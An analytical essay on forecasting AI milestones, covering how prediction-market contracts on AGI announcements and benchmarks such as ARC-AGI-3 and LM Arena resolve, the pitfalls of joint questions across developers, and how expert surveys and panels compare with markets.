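The competition would be weaker on joint AI questions. An AI system could cover all 45 pairs among ten developers by offering to buy 100 contracts on each pair at 20 cents and to sell 100 at 40. Backing those offers would take $80 a pair, or $3,600 in all, which would cost $180 a year at 5% interest. The research would also be cheap, since the system could use one model of chip supply and staffing for every pair. A sponsor could cover these costs and some losses to insiders for less than one analyst's salary.

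AI systems might not quote accurate prices in these markets. On 11 February, the Grok 4.20 account lost 9% in about five hours because several related positions settled against it together. A trader that misjudges how its own bets are linked may also misjudge how developers are linked. Several AI systems quoting the same pair would do little to correct each other's errors if they had read the same articles and learned from similar data. The market would look busy, with narrow spreads and constant updates, but its prices would reflect little more than one opinion. A sponsor could get that opinion by asking a model directly, so the exchange adds something only if better-informed people trade against it.

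## Why few AI milestones can be settled cleanly

Traders, human or AI, bet on a contract's wording as well as on the technology. Astral Codex Ten records a new slang word, "rulescuck", for a trader who loses an otherwise far-sighted bet on a technicality. AI milestones produce many technicalities because people disagree about what counts as AGI, and the tests of AI models can change or become too easy within months.

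### What a question needs

Traders need to know which public source will settle a question, exactly what it measures, and on what date. They also need to know what happens if there is a tie or the source changes.

Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* concerned a contest on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. The question's rules specify the leaderboard and the column to read. If two models tie, the one with the lower cost per task wins. If they still tie, the answer listed first wins. The rules also cover disqualified models, and if the organisers postpone the contest, the question's closing date moves with it.

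A market with clear rules can still measure something other than what traders care about. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* depended on the score of the contest's top prize winner. The winner scored 24%, according to ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC tests, so the market resolved No. One trader had asked whether the organisers might reopen the contest for GPT-5.2, but under the rules only the prize winner's score counted, however well commercial models did.

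### Announcements in place of capabilities

There is no agreed test for AGI, so exchanges often wait for a company to claim it. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that relays Kalshi's contract, gives the rules on its page *When will any company achieve AGI?* The announcement "must explicitly state that the company has achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI, but nobody has to check what the system can do. Calling a system "AGI-like", "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" doesn't count.

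OpenAI came close to triggering such contracts when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that he expected people to look back and date AGI's creation to about this time, and perhaps to this model. *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (Bauschard, 2026) argues that this was a claim about history and that OpenAI did not officially declare it had built AGI. If so, Kalshi's contract should not pay.

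Other contracts leave more room for argument. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* says that Polymarket's contract pays if OpenAI "or an official representative" announces that the company has created AGI. Brockman is certainly a representative, but he was giving a personal opinion. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* notes that the contract relies on several sources and has no rule for choosing between them. Polymarket decides such cases through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome, which stands unless another person disputes it. Holders of UMA's cryptocurrency can vote on disputes. Brockman's words would have come closest to settling a contract like Manifold's *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?*, which accepts statements from key executives.

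A few days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that Astra had achieved AGI. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) counts two earlier declarations by Huang. The September declaration should not settle Kalshi's contract either, because Huang credited another company's model. In March he had defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but he did not mention that test this time.

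A company's reasons for claiming to have reached AGI can also change. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft were once due to end when OpenAI reached AGI, but the two companies removed that link in April 2026. One of the events in Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* is an OpenAI announcement of AGI "in the manner legally relevant" to the Microsoft agreement. Brockman said in September that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore", so the renegotiated contract may have made this event impossible.

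That Manifold market defines AGI as a system that scores above 95% on a combination of ten equally weighted abilities. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 58%. This is much closer to a measure of capability than an announcement is, but someone has to run the test on each new model. The rules also count a score "eventually" judged to be above 95%, so traders may learn the date of AGI long after it has passed.

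### Leaderboards and taste

Many AI contracts settle on LM Arena, which chooses the model scores that best fit its users' votes between anonymous answers. Under the usual Elo formula, the chance that users prefer model X to model Y is

1 / (1 + 10^((Y's score − X's score) / 400))

A 100-point lead means that users prefer the leading model's answer 64% of the time. Users vote for the answer they like, which is not always the more accurate one. The formula depends only on the gap between scores, so its predictions would stay the same if every model's score rose by 50 points. But that rise could settle a contract on whether any model reaches 1,550.

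People tend to favour longer answers and neat formatting. LM Arena's "style control" estimates how much these features affect the votes and removes that effect from the scores. Kalshi's contract on the top score before July 2026 used the unadjusted scores, according to Solflare's *AI capability growth before July?*. A model that writes long, tidy answers might score 1,555 without the adjustment and 1,540 with it, so the same votes would put it above a 1,550 threshold on one version of the leaderboard and below it on the other. Contracts also treat exact ties differently. Some pay out on the alphabetically first company, some on both companies and some on neither.

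Kalshi will settle its contract on the best coding model using LiveBench's leaderboard as it stands at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026, and later revisions won't count, 商傳媒 reports. This prevents long arguments over corrections, but any mistake on the leaderboard at that time would stand. It can also be unclear which company deserves credit for a model. In August, the fifth-place model came from Abacus.AI, one of the companies without a Kalshi contract, which had made it by further training Moonshot's Kimi K3.

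### Tests that wear out

A test can only separate developers while their scores are well above zero and well below the maximum. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and Astra scored up to 99.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra also scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A contract on which developer leads FrontierMath Tier 4 could now depend on a single faulty problem.

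Tests can also lose support or reach the limit of what they can measure. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, which measures whether models can fix real software bugs. METR, an organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI systems can complete, says it cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A contract on whether two developers' models will both reach 40 hours would therefore have no dependable source to settle it.

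Even a published score may change within a day. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a Fortune journalist compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five changed figures. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. If a contract on Anthropic reaching 80% had used that page, its answer would have gone from Yes to No and back to Yes.

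The score a model must reach can be as uncertain as the score it achieved. Manifold's *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* resolves Yes if a model scores at or above the human baseline, as judged by the test's creators. One trader took the baseline to be 100%, which would leave Astra's 99.9% short. But ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and concluded that it had surpassed human parity by that measure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A trader could argue for Yes or No depending on which of these figures they use.

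### The first developer to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3

Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* looked easy to settle. It had a numerical threshold and a public source, ARC Prize's verified leaderboard. The creator planned to extend the closing date until somebody reached the threshold.

In April 2026, the creator noticed a gap in the rules. A programmer had reported scoring about 80% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, by running Claude Opus 4.6 with a fairly simple harness, the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what information it keeps between moves. The creator asked traders whether such results should count if they reached the verified leaderboard.

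The traders disagreed about how to resolve the question. One wanted to count any score unless the hidden games had leaked, because nobody could define a harness objectively. Another wanted to accept whatever ARC Prize listed and split the payout if several developers passed 50% at the same time. A third idea was to pay the developer that had released its model first, regardless of when it was tested. The creator had not made a final decision but leaned towards excluding outside harnesses, since otherwise the question would become "which lab submits a harness to the verification process first".

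ARC Prize also adopted more generous scoring rules after trading had begun, according to Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, a companion market by another user. The market's creator decided to use the new rules because the original scoring data were not public. Bets made under the old rules therefore became bets on an easier target.

In July, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing the harness. ARC Prize's harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them.

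On 3 September, ARC Prize published two sets of scores for Astra on the hidden games. Its Standard harness treats every developer's model the same way and lets the model choose which notes to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for preserving reasoning and shortening long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort:

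| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

It is unclear whether the creator has settled the Manifold market, but the answer should be OpenAI. Astra passed 50% with both harnesses, whereas Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%. It is mostly luck that the choice of harness didn't matter. With a threshold of 70%, Astra would have passed only with the Provider Adapter, a case the rules didn't cover. The creator had objected to harnesses built by outsiders, but ARC Prize ran the Provider Adapter itself, using features that OpenAI sells with the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses, so naming the leaderboard no longer identifies a single score.

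The same problem arose with an earlier ARC test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within a $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* had a similar cost limit, and one trader argued for No because o3 had passed 85% only by spending far more. The market's creator had admitted that it was unclear how to apply the limit to a private model with no public price.

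### Capabilities that stay inside a company

A developer may reach a milestone and tell nobody. A commenter on Manifold's *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* pointed out that if OpenAI achieved AGI internally and kept quiet, nobody could run a market on it. Contracts therefore depend on when a company publishes or releases something, which may be long after the capability exists. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, so outsiders may never learn what that model could do or when it became able to do it.

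Secrecy is especially damaging to questions about the gap between developers. Suppose A reaches a milestone in March and publishes at once, while B reaches it in April and publishes in December. They were one month apart, but a contract on whether they arrive within six months of each other would settle No. If B has a policy of keeping its strongest models private, the contract's price may depend more on what B discloses than on its research progress.

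### Why two developers are harder to judge than one

A joint question needs to use the same version of the same test, with the same set-up, for both developers. For example, whether OpenAI and Anthropic have both reached 50% on ARC-AGI-3 depends on which harness counts. With the Standard harness, Astra qualifies at 62.7%, but Claude Opus 5 falls short at 30.2%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Opus 5 with Strands' own harness, and Nvidia built another that cleared every level. If any harness counts, both developers have succeeded. The Manifold market on who was first avoided this problem because it needed only one clear winner.

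LiveBench's questions change over time, so a score of 85% in January may not mean the same thing as 85% in November. A change in the test can also make developers look more closely linked than they are. If ARC Prize adopts more generous scoring, every developer's score may rise in the same week. Traders who expect this should raise the joint price, even if the developers have nothing else in common.

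Each leg is another chance for something to go wrong. If every leg has an independent 10% chance of an unclear result, a two-leg contract has a 19% chance of at least one, and a four-leg contract has a 34% chance. The rules then have to state what happens to the whole contract. Suppose a trader pays 36 cents for a combination on A and B. A succeeds, but the test closes before anyone can measure B, whose own contract stands at 50 cents. The trader could reasonably receive

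- 36 cents, if an unclear leg cancels the whole contract and the exchange refunds the price,
- 50 cents, if B's leg settles at its last price and the payout is the product of the two legs, or
- $1, if the exchange drops B's leg and pays on A alone.

Refunds can distort a contract's price. Suppose there is a 36% chance that both developers would succeed, and in a third of those cases the owner retires the test as too easy before both have official scores. The contract then pays $1 in 24% of cases, refunds the buyer in 12% and pays nothing in 64%, so its fair price is 24/88, or about 27 cents. That price understates the chance of joint success by about nine points because the refunds remove the cases in which progress was fastest.

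A conditional question cancels the forecasts for whichever outcome does not occur. In *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, Metaculus asked when AGI would arrive if three developers limited their models' capabilities and when it would arrive if they did not. The condition resolved No, so Metaculus annulled the "if yes" forecasts, which had a central date of May 2030. The "if no" forecasts had a central date of April 2028. Nobody can ever check whether the two-year difference was right, because only one of the two situations could occur.

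### A joint question with fewer gaps

Many of these problems are avoidable. A better question might be "Will OpenAI and Anthropic each have a model that scores at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by 31 December 2027?", with these rules:

- The source is ARC Prize's leaderboard. Only scores that ARC Prize has verified on its semi-private games count.
- The score must come from the Standard harness, at any level of reasoning effort and any cost. A published score of 90.0% counts and 89.9% does not.
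- ARC Prize must publish both scores by noon Eastern time on the closing date. The dates on which the companies trained or released the models do not matter.
- A model counts only for the company that originally trained it. Versions that another company has trained further do not count.
- If ARC Prize changes the games, scoring or harness, only scores from the version in use when trading opened count. Corrections count if ARC Prize publishes them before the deadline.
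- If ARC Prize stops testing models, the question settles on the scores it has already published. There are no refunds.

Both developers can succeed, so the question needs no rule for ties. The 90% threshold leaves room for progress, since Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. An exchange should also list a separate contract on each developer under identical rules, so that traders can compare the price of the joint contract with the prices of the two separate ones.

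The last rule avoids the distortion from refunds, but the answer would be No if both developers' models could score above 90% and one developer never submitted its model. The price would therefore be the probability that ARC Prize measures both above 90%, which is lower than the probability that both could do it. ARC Prize is also not an entirely independent source, because AI developers help to fund ARC-AGI-3. It has appointed a panel of academics to audit its verification process, which should reduce that concern.

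### Many questions, few independent answers

Even if an exchange fixed every contract's wording and settled hundreds of AI questions a year, it could still have very little evidence about whether its prices were accurate, because a single event can affect many of them. Astra's arrival on 3 September affected Manifold's markets on who would reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3, when that would happen and whether a model would match people. Treating those as three separate tests of traders' judgment would count one surprise three times.

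For example, AI progress might be slow in three years out of four, with each of 20 milestones having a 10% chance of happening, and fast in the other year, with each having a 90% chance. If nobody can tell in advance which kind of year it will be, the right forecast for every milestone is 30%, which implies six of the 20 on average. But on average two happen in a slow year and 18 in a fast one, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster will look far too optimistic or far too pessimistic almost every year.

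If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two questions, n questions provide about as much information about average calibration as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. In this example ρ is 0.57, so the 20 questions are worth 1.7. A thousand questions in the same year would still be worth less than two.

Comparing forecasters is difficult for the same reason. Someone who always answers 10% will usually beat someone who gives the correct 30%:

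| Forecast | Average Brier score, slow year | Average Brier score, fast year | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Always 10% | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.25 |

The pessimist has the better expected score in three years out of four, and the mistake becomes obvious only in a fast year. Anyone judging the two forecasters by a single year's results would probably choose the worse one.

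Counting settled joint questions overstates how much evidence they provide about the accuracy of an exchange's prices. With ten developers, ten results decide the answers for all 45 pairs. If four developers succeed, six pairs settle Yes and 39 settle No, and one more success changes four of those answers. An exchange could advertise 45 settled joint questions from a single year in which every developer's result depended on the same new training method. To learn whether its joint prices were accurate, it would need results from many years, or from milestones that depend on different causes.

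## Surveys and expert panels compared with markets

Settled AI questions are too few and too closely linked to show quickly whether an exchange's joint prices are accurate. Surveys and expert panels can also forecast milestones, including ones that no exchange could settle. To cover all 45 pairs of ten developers, a survey needs only a longer questionnaire, while an exchange needs a group of traders for each pair. But respondents usually have no money at stake, and their answers go out of date.

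### AI Impacts' survey of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published the latest results in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the previous round, which 2,778 researchers answered.

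The main question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast has moved much closer:

| Survey | Year when HLMI reaches a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

These dates depend partly on how AI Impacts combines the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs, each made up of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and then merges the curves, and that both steps require judgement. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 90%, 20% and 10%, their mean is 40% but their median is 20%. The merged curve can therefore reach 50% in quite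 different years, depending on whether the analyst uses the mean or the median.

Question wording also affects forecasts. Some respondents give the year by which they think HLMI will reach a given probability, while others give its probability by a given year. Both questions concern the same belief, but Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that framing can shift the date by 10 to 15 years.

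An even larger gap appears when AI Impacts asks about occupations instead of tasks. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people by 2098, 56 years after the date for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation by the time they can do every task. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and wording may contribute.

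Different people answered the two questions, so perhaps no respondent contradicted themselves. If prices on an exchange were inconsistent in the same way, a trader could profit by buying the contract on occupations and betting against the one on tasks. But few would bother, because at 5% interest a dollar payable in 2098 is worth about 3 cents today.

The choice of respondents is another source of error. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. A survey by the website AI Digest attracted very different respondents. Their median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task is 2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That definition is a little easier to meet than AI Impacts' because it leaves out physical work,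 but the 12-year difference probably also reflects who chose to answer, since neither group is a random sample of people who understand AI.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), FRI surveys 339 experts every month, including computer scientists and economists. It also surveys members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments).

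AI Impacts surveys mostly new people each time, so its median could change because the mix of respondents changed. A panel can question the same people again. FRI asked twice how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times raised their estimates slightly on average over nine months, the experts from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89.

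The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers the survey of 20 April to 11 May. In the survey, AGI meant a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

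An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 80% × 50%, or 40%, rather than 50%. The same expert would reach 50% some time between 2050 and 2065, because experts gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065 if it arrives this century, which works out to 80% × 75%, or 60%, overall.

FRI asks what the panel will agree on because it wants questions that it can eventually score. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, misreported one such question, stating that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that even someone who reasons perfectly could give different answers to these two questions.

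For example, an expert might see a 10% chance of rapid progress and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens. If it doesn't, the expert expects 15% to choose "rapid" anyway because they judge progress differently. The expected share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%, more than twice the expert's 10% estimate. FRI corrected its wording but maintained that the main findings were unaffected. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) adds that the wording of a question also changed people's estimates in a 2023 FRI survey on existential risk.

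### Why separate medians are not a joint forecast

LEAP's questions about AGI and benchmark scores ask when any AI system will reach a milestone, so they don't distinguish between one successful developer and five. Asking about each developer separately would not be enough either. Imagine that three panelists give these dates for developers A and B:

| Panelist | A succeeds | B succeeds | Both have succeeded |
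|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2027 | 2033 | 2033 |
| Second | 2029 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Third | 2034 | 2030 | 2034 |
| Median | 2029 | 2030 | 2033 |

Two of the three panelists expect to wait until at least 2033 for both A and B to succeed. If a survey published only the separate medians, readers would expect both to have succeeded by 2030.

Single probabilities have the same problem, because the Fréchet bounds usually leave a wide range for the joint one.

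Multiplying a panel's average probabilities can also understate the joint probability, even when every panelist treats the developers as independent. Suppose an optimist gives developers A and B an 80% chance each, and a pessimist gives them 20% each. The optimist's joint probability is 64% and the pessimist's is 4%, for an average of 34%. Multiplying the panel's average for A by its average for B gives only 50% × 50%, or 25%. The results differ because the panelists disagree about how hard the milestone is, and that uncertainty affects both developers at once, as uncertainty about chip supply would. The organizers therefore have to ask each panelist for the joint probability before averaging.

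### Assigning forecasters to markets or polls

Most comparisons between markets and surveys involve different people answering different questions. The best exception is *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017). The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned more than 2,400 volunteers to either a market or a prediction poll to forecast 261 geopolitical events over two seasons of the IARPA tournament. Market members traded through an order book and were ranked by their earnings. Poll members worked alone or in teams, stated probabilities they could revise at any time, and competed for the best Brier score.

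In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market after Atanasov and colleagues gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then moved the resulting average away from 50%.

A small example shows how much these adjustments can do. Two equally skilled forecasters answered this week, with 80% and 70%. Three others last answered months ago, with 50%, 40% and 30%. The simple average is 54%. Counting only this week's answers raises it to 75%. The last adjustment replaces a probability p with

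pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where a is greater than 1. With a = 1.5, 75% becomes 84%. The reason for doing this is that each person knows only part of the evidence and so tends to give a cautious answer, and averaging cautious answers produces another cautious answer. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.06 and then to 0.03. If it doesn't, the same changes make the score worse, so an analyst needs results from past questions to choose the weights.

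A market makes some of these adjustments without an analyst. The price depends on current offers, so old opinions stop affecting it when traders cancel their orders or others trade against them. Traders who have been right also have more money to bet. The market may therefore have beaten the simple average largely by giving more weight to recent forecasts and skilled forecasters, which an analyst can also do with a poll.

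The polls' advantage over markets was greatest early in long-running questions, when sponsors of AI forecasts most want an answer. But the analysts could judge forecasters by their records on many geopolitical questions that had settled within months. A new panel on AI milestones would have few results by which to judge its forecasters.

*Are Markets More Accurate than Polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) compares the two methods on the same people. Before each trade, traders had to state how likely they thought the event was. Their stated beliefs, pooled using similar adjustments, were at least as accurate as the prices. Combining the beliefs with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, so the prices did not fully reflect what the traders knew. This agrees with the coin experiment, in which a repeated poll did at least as well as any market.

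Nikos Bosse compared Metaculus with Manifold's play-money markets in *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* (2023). On 64 questions that appeared on both sites, Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.084 and Manifold 0.107, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64. However, Metaculus usually had many more forecasters per question, and Bosse did not choose the questions at random.

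Markets don't necessarily need real money to be accurate. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared a real-money exchange with a play-money one on 208 American football games and found them about equally accurate. But football has plenty of fans who will research a game for points and pride, and an obscure contract on two AI developers may not attract many people willing to do the same.

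### How forecasts of AI progress have scored

FRI ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects including AI, climate change and nuclear war. They worked in teams, and FRI rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast better. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the biggest surprises come from AI. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

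| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but these results are correlated, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 would probably have missed all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

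The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper in 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. The typical individual forecaster failed to beat a program that simply extended the current trend. The group's median was considerably more accurate than the typical individual, but it did not clearly beat the program either.

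Respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 had an easier task because they were forecasting only about a year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that they expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests whether AI can operate a computer, they expected 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, their forecast was about 20 points too low.

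Two of these three forecasts were well below the result, so the AI Futures Project is generous in summarising them as about right on benchmarks. The respondents also underestimated AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Their success with FrontierMath is little reason to trust their 2030 date for human-level AI, which depends on much more than next year's test scores.

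### The International Mathematical Olympiad of 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of AI, had been debating whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. They wanted a prediction they disagreed on, and chose whether an AI would win gold by 2025.

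In February 2022, Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the International Math Olympiads (IMO) up to 2025, and 8% that one would reach a gold-medal score. Yudkowsky had already said at least 16%. He then noticed that the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing competition for AI systems, required developers to release their system publicly before the contest. He worried that a real success might not count under such a rule, so he applied his 16% to whether the capability would exist by the end of 2025. Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* lists the terms as below 8% for Christiano and above 16% for Yudkowsky, and would resolve Yes if either man acknowledged success.

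In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had scored 28 points at that year's International Math Olympiad, one point short of gold. *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* shows the price on Manifold jumping by 20 and 30 percentage points around the time of news about AI and mathematics, including the DeepMind result. Traders' comments mention prices of 70%, 82% and 85%, and one trader called the rise to 85% "a pretty crazy vibeshift compared to a year ago".

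The traders then argued over whether a new model could qualify by taking the 2024 exam late. One thought it should count if the developer could confirm that the model had never seen the problems. Another pointed out that the terms required an AI built before the contest. Christiano settled the matter by saying he would judge only on the 2025 olympiad.

A second Manifold market covered only the 2025 contest and required human time limits and a report within a month. *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* recorded a price of 69% when traders had staked 110,000 units of play money. By the time the total had reached 150,000, the price had moved away from the correct answer to 52%, according to a later copy of that page.

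On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. Both systems solved the first five of the six problems. Former medallists graded OpenAI's answers, while the olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's.

| Forecast | Time of forecast | Chance of gold | Brier score |
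|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | February 2022 | Below 8% | Above 0.85 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | Above 16% | Below 0.71 |
| Tournament superforecasters | By October 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Tournament domain experts | By October 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Manifold, any olympiad to 2025 | After July 2024 | 85% | 0.02 |
| Manifold, 2025 olympiad only | Later of the two prices | 52% | 0.23 |

Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano had called gold likely, but Yudkowsky's forecast gave it at least twice the probability that Christiano's did. Someone who had trusted both equally should now favor Yudkowsky's view by at least two to one. That is modest evidence on a question as broad as how AI advances.

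The 52% price was for success by any AI, and none of these forecasts estimated the chance that two developers would both succeed. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the only contenders, with equal and independent chances, each would have had a 31% chance of success and both would have succeeded 9% of the time. If they were instead certain to succeed or fail together, the chance of both succeeding would have been 52%.

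The matching scores suggest that the two developers had advanced for similar reasons, though one olympiad can't establish that. The two-day gap between their announcements doesn't show that they were ready at the same time, because every developer had to wait for the same exam. One could have been ready months before the other. The outcome of a market on whether both would announce within a week would have depended mostly on the olympiad's timetable.

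### LEAP forecasts that events are overtaking

Most LEAP questions are still open, but some forecasts already look too low. In spring 2026, FRI asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI completes four times out of five, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest on record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3.

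On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year and came within 18 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months left. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours, 2.6 times the Mythos figure, in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028.

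An earlier LEAP survey asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of programming-contest problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts, although a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of the problems by 2030. FRI notes that forecasters in the 2022 tournament had underestimated AI's scores on three other tests. The median can be a poor summary when a large minority disagrees so strongly, and forecasters' accuracy on resolved questions may eventually show which group deserves more weight.

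LEAP also asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's own forecasting test. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems' scores are statistically hard to distinguish from the superforecasters'. For one system, from the company Cassi AI, a gap as large as the one measured would arise by chance 41% of the time if the two were equally good. These results suggest that the best systems are about as good as superforecasters but don't show that they are better, so they don't settle LEAP's question.

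Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that FRI's summary made superforecasters sound more "bullish" about AI than the full results did. Good Judgment has an interest in this dispute because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the disagreement is still a good reason to read the full distribution of a panel's answers instead of a headline median.

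### AGI dates and what they refer to

Forecasts of "AGI" differ by decades partly because they refer to different events. Metaculus has two main AGI questions. The "weakly general AI" question requires a single system that can pass a Turing test, solve common-sense language puzzles, do well on a school mathematics exam and play an old Atari game. The "first general AI system" question requires one that can pass a harder, two-hour Turing test, answer exam questions in many subjects, write programs and control a robot that assembles a model car. Neither question requires AI to replace human workers.

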